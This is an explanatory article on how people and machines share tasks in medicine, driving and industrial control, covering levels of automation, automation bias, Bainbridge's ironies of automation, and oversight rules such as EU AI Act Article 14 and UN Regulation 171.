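# Human–machine collaboration in sensing, learning and decision-making

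## What it means for people and machines to share a task

In human–machine collaboration, a person shares a task with a device or program that takes in information, evaluates it, and either acts on the result or passes it to the person. Examples include software that marks suspicious tissue on a medical image, cars that steer while the driver watches the road, and programs that check a clinician's notes for mistakes. Researchers in engineering, psychology, medicine and computer science study how to divide the work between person and machine, which should make the final decision, and whether the two make fewer mistakes together than either would alone. Most of the measured evidence comes from medicine and driving.

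### One examination, step by step

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera at its tip through the patient's large bowel to look for polyps, small growths on the bowel lining, some of which turn into cancer if nobody removes them. In some hospitals, the video also runs through a program such as GI Genius, made by Cosmo Artificial Intelligence, which outlines anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor then moves the camera closer, perhaps rinses the spot, and decides whether it is a polyp or only a fold or a bubble. If it is a polyp, the doctor also decides whether to remove it.

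The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has set written limits on the program's role. The conditions set out with its *De Novo Classification Request for GI Genius* require the maker to state in the labelling that the device is not for diagnosing or characterising lesions and does not replace clinical decision making. The FDA (2023) placed this type of software in class II, a middle tier of risk, by an order that includes special controls. On 29 May, the FDA (2026) cleared the latest version of the product for sale.

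This examination involves sensing, deciding and learning. Both the doctor and the program sense, or gather information, but not independently. The program can only search what the doctor points the camera at, so neither can see a polyp behind a fold that the camera never passes. The program decides only whether to draw an outline, while the doctor decides everything that affects the patient. Learning mostly happens outside the examination room. Developers train such a program on images in which people have already marked the polyps, and the doctor has learned from years of practice.

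Other products combine these differently. In a car with steering assistance, the cameras and the driver both monitor the road, but the car makes the moment-to-moment steering decisions and the driver steps in when something looks wrong. When a program checks a clinician's notes, the clinician does all the sensing, and the program works from whatever the clinician wrote down, including any omissions. *Intelligent Products and Equipment Led by New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Tan, Liu and Xu, 2018) lists five arrangements for making decisions: machine autonomy, people-assisted machines, negotiation between person and machine, machine-assisted people, and fully manual decisions. Other engineers have drawn up more detailed scales, known as levels of automation. The colonoscopy program is an example of machine-assisted people.

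When a person and a machine share a task, both can learn. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, point out that a system may learn from new interactions, adapt to its user's habits or stay unchanged, while the user's expertise may grow through working with the machine or degrade through relying on it too much. A program's outline around a flat, pale polyp might teach a doctor what flat polyps look like. It might also lead the doctor to search less carefully, assuming that the program will find any polyps that matter. Researchers call the loss of an ability that someone once had deskilling. A trainee who has always had the outlines may never learn to search without them in the first place. The two kinds of learning can also form a loop, because if developers train the next version on examinations that doctors carried out with the present one, the present version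 will have already influenced some of the doctors' labels.

### Intelligent products

The engineering literature calls devices of this sort intelligent products, a term that came from manufacturing and at first had little to do with users. Pérez Hernández and Reiff-Marganiec, in *Classifying Smart Objects using Capabilities*, cite an early definition that requires a product to have a unique identity, the ability to communicate, a store of data about itself, a language to communicate in, and some capacity to make decisions. A crate with a radio tag and a database entry could come close to meeting this definition.

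Meyer, Främling and Holmström (2009), in *Intelligent Products*, proposed a classification along three independent dimensions, which Pérez Hernández and Reiff-Marganiec summarise as follows.

- **Level of intelligence.** At the lowest level the product only handles information. Above that it notifies someone of a problem, and at the top it makes decisions and can manage its own life.
- **Location of intelligence.** The computing may sit in the object itself, or the object may reach it through a network.
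- **Aggregation.** An intelligent item is a single unit. An intelligent container is a compound product made up of other products.

The colonoscopy program fits the middle level fairly well, since it raises an alert and leaves the rest to someone else, but only by analogy. A product that manages its own life looks after its own location, condition and repairs, whereas the colonoscopy program reports on a patient. Pérez Hernández and Reiff-Marganiec make the related criticism that the classification barely considers interaction with users, who appear only as receivers of information. It doesn't account for users who disagree with the alert or stop looking because of it.

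Later definitions moved closer to the products that matter for collaboration. Tan and colleagues, writing about Chinese industrial policy, characterise intelligent products by self-sensing, self-adaptation, self-learning and self-decision-making. They usefully distinguish self-adaptation, in which a machine adjusts its settings to current conditions, from self-learning, in which it keeps the improvement. They also report that a Chinese government plan named eight intelligent products to develop, including connected vehicles and systems that help to diagnose disease from medical images. Their account of self-decision-making is less tidy, because they define it as control without human intervention but list under it the five arrangements above, most of which involve a person.

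A working definition for collaboration has to include the user. An intelligent product can then be defined as a device or program that gathers data, adapts to it, and informs or makes decisions together with its user. All the adapting may happen before the sale, as when a maker trains the software once and ships it unchanged.

### Where the idea came from

Turchi and colleagues trace the hope of a real partnership in thinking between people and computers to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). In 1957 Licklider, an American psychologist, had tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once they were plotted. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters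 had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable and then a few seconds reading off the answer. Licklider acknowledged that this was a sample of one, but he drew from it a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

Licklider expected computers to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but to keep "a clearly secondary status" there. Pattern-matching is the main job of software that outlines polyps, and the software remains secondary more because of regulation and because a doctor is at the controls than because of any general weakness at the task. Licklider also gave people the job of handling very improbable situations, which is much the same job that the driver of a self-steering car has. He noted that the combined probability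 of such situations is often too large to neglect.

Licklider distinguished his symbiosis from "humanly extended machines", systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, where people stayed on to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He did not expect the symbiosis to be permanent. He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the useful period of working together might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

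The Chinese research programme on hybrid-augmented intelligence starts from a firmer view of the human role. Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, argue that many of the problems people face are so uncertain and open-ended that no machine, however intelligent, can replace people completely. They describe two hybrid models. In the human-in-the-loop model, a person takes part while the system works. In the cognitive-computing model, engineers build an imitation of human thinking (intuitive reasoning, causal models, memory) into the machine-learning system. Only the human-in-the-loop model keeps an actual person in the task, so evidence about how people respond to machine advice applies directly only to that model.

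Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, treat perceiving the situation and deciding as separate layers. They recommend human-led decisions with a person in the loop for highly uncertain, open-ended tasks, and machine-led decisions with a built-in cognitive model for more predictable ones. They add a joint arrangement in which person and machine decide as equals because their strengths complement each other.

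A person and a machine with complementary strengths may make better decisions together, but this has to be tested, and it depends on what happens when they disagree. If the machine is already more accurate at a task, a person with the final say can make the result worse.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a doctor checks 100 images for signs of disease. For each image, the doctor writes down an answer before seeing the machine's, then gives a final answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts such cases by whether the doctor's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were each right or wrong. The numbers below are invented.

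| Doctor alone | Machine | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 70 | Both agree and both are right |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | Doctor rejects wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | Induced error, from automation bias |
| wrong | right | right | 10 | Rescued error |
| wrong | right | wrong | 6 | Self-anchoring |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 | Both fail on the same case |

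The doctor working alone is right in 80 cases (70 + 4 + 6), and the machine working alone is right in 86 (70 + 10 + 6). The doctor working with the machine is right in 84 (70 + 4 + 10).

This result is augmentation, in which person and machine together do better than the person alone. It is not synergy, which many papers call complementarity, in which they do better than either alone. In the notation of Campagner and colleagues, *H* is the person's judgment, *A* the machine's, *F* the final decision and *X* the truth. Augmentation requires Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*), and synergy also requires Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*). According to Turchi and colleagues, augmentation is the usual finding in published studies and synergy is rare, a shortfall they call the synergy gap.

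The other terms describe single cases. A rescued error is a case the person would have got wrong alone but got right with the machine, and an induced error is the reverse. Automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice when one's own judgment or the available evidence was right, produced all six induced errors in the table. Self-anchoring is the opposite fault, keeping one's own wrong answer when the machine's advice was right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which this doctor did in 14 of the 26 disagreements. If the doctor had kept three more of their own right answers, the pair would have scored 87 and beaten the machine. With perfect reliance, the pair would still have scored only 96, because both were wrong on four images. Error correlation is the extent to which the two fail on the same cases.

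The doctor alone makes 20 mistakes per hundred cases and the doctor with the machine makes 16, so average accuracy has gone up. Yet six of those 16 are mistakes the doctor would not have made alone. The six patients harmed are not the ten who benefited, and the average doesn't show which group had the more serious errors. If the corrected mistakes were harmless growths taken for cancer and the new ones were missed cancers, the harm would outweigh the benefit of four more correct answers per hundred.

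Campagner and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 21 specialists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel growths, before and after seeing the output of an AI tool. The specialists alone were right 77% of the time, the tool 73%, and the specialists with the tool 80%. This is synergy, because the combination did better than either alone. After the specialists saw the tool's output, 1,072 wrong answers became right and 713 right answers became wrong. The tool did not necessarily cause every change, since people sometimes revise an answer just because they look again. In 245 of the 1,072 improvements, the tool's own answer was wrong.

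### What different studies can show

Counts like these require recording the person's answer before the advice appears. In a live colonoscopy, the outline appears while the doctor is still looking, so nobody can say afterwards what the doctor would have concluded without it. Laboratory experiments can record both answers, which makes them the best source on rescued and induced errors, but they are less realistic. In five of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, the AI system was simulated.

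A randomised trial assigns patients or clinicians by lot to groups with or without the product, so it can show whether the product changes results in practice. However, a trial normally measures a difference between averages. Four more correct diagnoses per hundred could mean that the product corrected ten errors and caused six, or that it corrected four and caused none. Theoretical work can establish which patterns of error would make synergy possible or rule it out, but not how common those patterns are.

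Crash records cover far more driving than any trial could, but drivers choose when to switch assistance on, often on easy roads, so comparisons with ordinary driving can easily mislead. To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the machine. Accident investigators can reconstruct what one person saw and did in the seconds before a failure, in more detail than statistics provide, but one accident cannot show how often such failures happen. Surveys and usage records show who has these products, how often they use them and what they think of them, but an opinion such as a doctor's confidence in a program, though useful to know, does not measure how often the program is right.

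## Schemes for dividing tasks, authority and responsibility

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a task the person does and which the machine does. Most of the general schemes came from aviation, undersea work and industrial control rooms, and makers of cars and medical software later adopted them.

### Fitts's list

In the summer of 1950, ten American psychologists met to plan research for a future air traffic control system. Fitts edited their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). The group considered four possible roles for people. People could have no part in the control system, monitor automatic equipment, routinely perform a few critical functions, or do most of the critical work with the help of better displays and computers. To choose among these roles, the group compared what people and machines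 did well.

| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
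| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, pilots sat blindfolded in a moving aircraft until they lost their bearings. Once they could see their instruments again, they took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have reacted much faster. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

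Engineers often read the list as a rule that each function should go to whichever side does it better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that it became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts's group was more careful than the nickname suggests, comparing people with "present-day machines" and warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Two of the human strengths, perceiving patterns and reasoning from examples to a general rule, now describe fairly well what developers train machine-learning programs to do, including those that outline polyps.

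The discussion around the list has held up better than the list itself. Fitts's group thought that people were poor monitors because during long periods of inactivity they become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who had to take over in an emergency would also need to know what the traffic had been doing just beforehand. The group therefore wanted people to have active tasks, and proposed that machines should generally monitor people rather than the reverse. For instance, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The group also noted that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand. They presented the claim about monitoring as a hypothesis, and suggested testing it in power plants and at military lookout posts.

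Anyone applying the list to a new product lacks the necessary facts, because they must predict how well people would perform each function in a system that nobody has built. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 1985 judgement that such data did not exist and probably never would, and add that the data were still missing more than 65 years after Fitts. The list also assigns each function wholly to the person or wholly to the machine, although many products divide a single function between them.

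### Ten levels of automation

Undersea work was poorly suited to either fully manual control or full automation. An operator on the surface had to control a mechanical arm despite murky water and a poor communication link, but no one could yet build a robot that would do the job unaided. In the 1970s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were developing an arm that an operator could teach to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box. The operator then let the computer run the sequence, and could take back control at any time by pulling on the control stick.

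Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) describes ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In the short version that most later writers reprint, the computer at level 4 suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before acting. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

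Levels 5 and 6 look almost the same, but if a distracted operator does nothing, the action goes ahead at level 6 and not at level 5. For an irreversible action, such as giving a drug, level 5 is safer if the machine is often wrong. Level 6 is safer if delay is the greater danger, as when a car is about to hit something.

The levels spread well beyond undersea work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) includes a table of them and advises that an automated system should keep its user informed of its current mode and what it is about to do. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

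### A separate level for each stage

A single level of automation for a whole product doesn't show which parts of the job are automated. A hospital program that works out a diagnosis by itself but leaves the treatment to a doctor could be rated as highly automated, and so could a pump that delivers a drug by itself at a rate the doctor has chosen. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed assigning a separate level to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

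The table places three products on this grid. The car controls both steering and speed while the driver watches the road, and the notes program is assumed to flag mistakes and suggest corrections.

| Product | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy program | Low: the doctor aims the camera | Medium: the program outlines likely polyps and the doctor checks them | None | None |
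| Car with steering and speed assistance | High: the car has its own sensors | High: the car locates lanes and other vehicles | High for steering and speed, none for the destination | High: the car steers and brakes |
| Program that checks clinical notes | None: the clinician supplies the notes | Medium: the program flags possible mistakes | Low: it suggests a correction | None |

The grid makes it easier to see where a mistake could enter. If the colonoscopy program misses a polyp, the doctor can still find it, because the doctor is looking at the same picture and makes every later decision. If the car misreads a lane marking, the error affects its steering unless the driver notices and intervenes.

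These grades are judgements, and another engineer might reasonably rate the notes program's analysis high. The grid also does not show that the driver has to watch the road the whole time, even though the car scores high on nearly everything.

### Who has to watch the road

The driving levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, describe how tasks are divided between the driver and the car. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, and at Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. From Level 2 upwards the car controls both, and the levels differ in who watches the road and who takes over when the system can't continue.

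| SAE level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over when the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Car | Driver, all the time | Driver, possibly without any warning |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car, which brings itself to a safe state |

Levels 3 and 4 apply only in the conditions the maker designed the system for, such as motorways in good weather. Level 5 would have no such limits.

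At Level 2, drivers must watch the road and be ready to correct the car at any moment, even if the car lets them take their hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the driver may look away, if the law permits, but must stay awake and able to respond to a request to drive. At Level 4, a person in the car can sleep, and the car may also drive with no one in it.

The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the car, not how well either does its share, so a higher level does not mean a safer car. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the SAE standard also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in the speed and steering it is concerned with. Emergency braking is probably the closest thing in an ordinary car to what Fitts's group wanted, a machine that monitors a person and steps in to prevent a serious mistake.

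### The ironies of automation

Levels 2 and 3 both depend on a person who does little for long periods and then has to act well at short notice. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why this is hard. Its examples came mainly from factories and power plants, where operators supervised automatic controls, with a few from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable. They automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too difficult to automate, and perhaps little support in doing them. In most plants, these tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

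Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has only watched the plant for months may now be an inexperienced one. When the output then swings about, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. People also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

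Taking over from an automatic system also requires two kinds of knowledge. The operator needs a general understanding of the plant, which people acquire by controlling it and seeing what happens. The first operators of automated plants had often run the same process by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on skills the next generation would never have. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

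Monitoring is difficult to sustain. Bainbridge cited watchkeeping experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, which indicated that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Also, if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is not clear how the operator is supposed to recognise a bad one.

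Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators. Her suggestions included having operators briefly control the plant by hand in each shift and practise on simulators, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious.

The paper supports its argument with examples and contains few measurements of how much skill operators lost or how often they failed to take over. The argument also has limits, some of which Bainbridge stated herself. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, the machine can do so and nobody has to take over. If failures develop within seconds, she wrote, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The same reasoning applies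 to a Level 4 car, which has to reach a safe state without the driver's help. Her argument applies most strongly to Levels 2 and 3, where designers still rely on the driver.

### The objection that functions can't be swapped

Bainbridge thought that Fitts's approach was no longer enough, because it ignored how person and computer would work together and how people would keep up their skills. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected the method altogether. To allocate functions from a list, a designer has to assume that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job while the rest of the job stays the same. Dekker and Woods argued that this assumption is false, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of asking who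 does what.

The colonoscopy program illustrates their point. A table of functions would show the program taking over part of the searching and leaving the doctor's other work unchanged. It would not show that the doctor also has to check each outline, or that the outlines may change how carefully the doctor searches.

Dekker and Woods's idea of people and machines getting along has since become popular. *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science* (Xu, Gao and Ge, 2024) places the division of work by relative ability in a "mechanical era". It describes the present approach as treating intelligent machines as teammates, with researchers studying shared awareness, trust and decisions.

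People who defend function allocation reply that designers still have to decide whether each function will be automatic. Advice to make the machine a good teammate doesn't help an engineer decide whether a car should brake by itself, and it is hard to test. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that researchers could answer some complaints about the usefulness of stages and levels by simplifying parts of the scheme and elaborating others. David Kaber criticised the evidence for levels but still defended them as handy and as the best thing researchers had to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, who report Kaber's view, doubt that a model can be handy if it predicts poorly.

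Experience in industry gives the critics some support. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had adopted a policy of strictly defined levels and later dropped it. Pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which can't all be ranked in a single order from less to more automation. The revised policies let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

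Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different uses of levels. Levels are a reasonable way to describe a product, and a driver needs to know whether a car is at Level 2 or Level 3. The dispute is about whether a designer can use the level to predict how people will perform, which experiments can test.

### Better in routine, worse in failure

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage, or took on later stages as well. They calculated how closely the ranking of systems by automation matched the ranking of results, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

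The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked, so more automation usually meant better results. The correlation was −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. With more automation, people also tended to know less about what the system was currently doing (−0.29), which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Their workload fell somewhat, though that result was weaker. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

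The harm seemed most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. The assisted car does both, unlike the colonoscopy program, which only analyses. If the result holds outside the laboratory, designers could give people a lot of help with analysis at fairly low risk, but should be much more cautious about letting the machine choose what to do.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute whether this finding holds outside the laboratory. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students, and their results are too inconsistent to be much of a basis for designing a power plant. Routine performance improved with more automation in one experiment, with airline pilots, but got worse in another, in which military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The other two, one of them with air traffic controllers, showed no effect on routine performance.

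Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model's prediction that more automation reduces operators' situation awareness and worsens their performance when a fault occurs. Crews of expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room followed test procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation did not worsen their performance when a fault occurred, and their situation awareness improved by the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model had little to offer the designers of complex systems.

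Wickens and colleagues made five objections to this study.

- The fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close. The procedure system that was helping the operators kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the help itself fails.
- The test of situation awareness asked which plant readings were important, and did not ask what the readings currently were.
- The operators' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack pattern.
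- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The researchers had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and stood by their conclusion. The objection about the valve still seems the most serious. An operator with a working assistant might well handle a stuck valve better than one without, but that would not show how the operator would cope if the assistant gave a wrong instruction. So the control-room study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, though the 18 experiments don't establish it for experts either.

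Experiments on students who learn a task in a few hours also test only part of Bainbridge's argument, because these students have no long-practised skill to lose. Such experiments can show that people stop paying attention or lose track of what the system is doing, but researchers have to study experts over a much longer time to learn how years of automation affect their abilities.

### Authority and responsibility

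None of these schemes establishes who is answerable for a bad result. Authority is the power to make a decision take effect or to stop it, whereas responsibility is being answerable for the result. The ten levels describe authority. The person can approve an action at level 5, veto it at level 6 and do neither at level 10, but could be held responsible at any level.

In a computer-assisted colonoscopy, the doctor has both authority and responsibility. The program can't remove anything, and the doctor answers for what happens to the patient. In a Level 2 car, authority and responsibility are harder to keep with one person. The driver has the authority to overrule the car at any time and is expected to answer for how it drives, but the car makes nearly all the decisions and the driver may have only a second or two to notice a bad one. Bainbridge described the operator's job in an automated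 plant as boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire or keep up the abilities that the responsibility demands. Designers can avoid making people answerable for decisions they have no real chance to stop.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is an attempt to put such a requirement into law. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and obliges their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate to the system, the person overseeing it must be able to:

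- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The first three items cover the knowledge a person needs to use their authority well, and the last two cover the authority itself. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This matters because a stop button is of little use if an employee's manager expects them never to press it. But Article 14 sets no standard for how many of the system's errors an overseer should catch, and overseers who are aware of automation bias can still be affected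 by it.

The Act, passed in 2024, originally applied these duties to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, makers of medical devices do not yet have to comply with Article 14 under either timetable.

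Article 14 does not apply directly to cars because they come under separate vehicle-approval rules. For cars at about SAE Level 2, the relevant rule in Europe and many other countries is UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance systems, in force since September 2024. The United States does not use the UN's vehicle-approval system. Under Regulation No. 171, the driver remains responsible for driving and must be able to override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. The car must check that the driver is still engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond.

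The driver and the car monitor each other, which combines the arrangement Fitts's group distrusted, a human monitoring a machine, with the one they preferred, a machine monitoring a human. This should help with drivers who fall asleep or look at their phones. It is less certain to help with drivers who resemble the operator Bainbridge described, who copies down readings without taking them in. A camera can detect whether a driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver has noticed a stopped lorry ahead.

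## Common ways of arranging the collaboration

The same program can serve as a prompt, a second opinion or a safety net, depending on when its output appears and what the person can do in response. Most products use one of seven arrangements or combine several.

| Arrangement | Who sees the case first | Who can change the outcome | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | Both together | Person | Following wrong advice, or overlooking what the machine didn't mark |
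| Person first, then advice | Person | Person | Self-anchoring |
| Independent second reader | Both, separately | Whoever settles disagreements | Missed cases or false alarms, depending on the rule |
| Sorting and deferral | Machine | Machine for the cases it keeps, person for the rest | Machine mistakes that nobody checks |
| Safety net | Person | Person | Ignoring alerts, or taking silence as approval |
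| Supervisory control | Machine | Person, by taking over | Taking over too late |
| Shared control | Both together | Both | Confusion about who is in control |

### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

In a computer-assisted colonoscopy, the program outlines spots on the live picture. Immediate advice suits live work because the camera may have moved on a few seconds later. But the doctor may never form a separate opinion of a marked spot, which makes a wrong outline harder to reject.

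When the person goes first, they study the case and record an answer, then see the machine's answer and decide whether to change their own. This takes longer, but it preserves the person's judgement and leaves a record of what the advice changed. However, people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have already committed to.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial comparing the two orders. Seventy US physicians each worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75%, rising to 82% after they saw its advice. The gap between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps. Among physicians who answered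 first, the AI's advice raised that part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted the case and their own answers into the program together. The researchers had instructed the program to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that the physician's answer influenced its analysis anyway. A second opinion influenced by the first tends to repeat its mistakes. Designers can avoid this by running the program on the case alone and adding the physician's answer afterwards.

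### A second reader with a rule for disagreements

When the machine acts as an independent second reader, it and the person each examine the case without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a rule determines what happens. Some breast-screening programmes use AI this way, in place of one of the two radiologists who would normally read each mammogram.

The choice of rule has a large effect. Suppose the person and the machine each detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy people, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one flag is enough to call a patient back, the pair detects 96% of cancers but recalls nearly 10% of healthy people. If both must flag the patient, they recall only 0.25% of healthy people but detect just 64% of cancers. A third reader who examines only the disagreements can avoid some errors of both kinds, but this takes more expert time.

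In practice, human and machine mistakes are usually related. A cancer that is too faint for a radiologist to see may also be too faint for a program trained on radiologists' labels. A second reader adds less when its errors are more closely correlated with the first reader's.

### Sorting and deferral

In sorting, the machine examines every case first and moves the ones that look urgent to the front of the queue. A person still reads them all, so the main danger is that a serious case waits too long at the back.

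In deferral, the machine decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. For example, a program might clear 600 of 1,000 images as normal and send the other 400 to a doctor. If three of the 600 show disease, no doctor will see them, and the clinic may not discover the mistake until a patient falls ill. The clinic could estimate how often the program misses disease by having doctors check a random sample of the cleared images.

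Having the machine pass on the cases where it is least confident helps only if the person is more likely than the machine to be right about them. Deferral also changes the person's work. The 400 images passed to the person are harder on average than the original 1,000, and a doctor who rarely sees an ordinary healthy image may become worse at recognising one.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

In a safety-net arrangement, the person works as usual and the machine interrupts only when it detects a problem. AI Consult does this in the clinics of Penda Health, a social enterprise in Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and treats a very wide range of conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the program in detail.

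1. The clinical officer examines the patient and types notes into the electronic record.
2. When the officer finishes typing and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
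4. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer changes the entry or leaves it as it is. A change triggers another check.

Acknowledging a red alert doesn't commit the officer to following it, so authority over the diagnosis and treatment stays with the officer.

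Penda arrived at this design through trial and error. An earlier version worked only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic and tried running them when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which could produce a series of inappropriate pop-ups.

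Clinicians did not always act on the alerts. At the start of the rollout, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in a comparison group who couldn't see the alerts. After Penda made the program faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, the rate fell to 20%. A later trial did not find a significant difference in treatment failures. As part of that trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

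Visits that received a green tick could still contain errors. In the study by Korom and colleagues, which OpenAI funded, independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. They found errors in the choice of tests in around 30% of visits, whatever the colour. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these figures are rough. The figures also don't show whether clinicians became less careful after seeing a tick.

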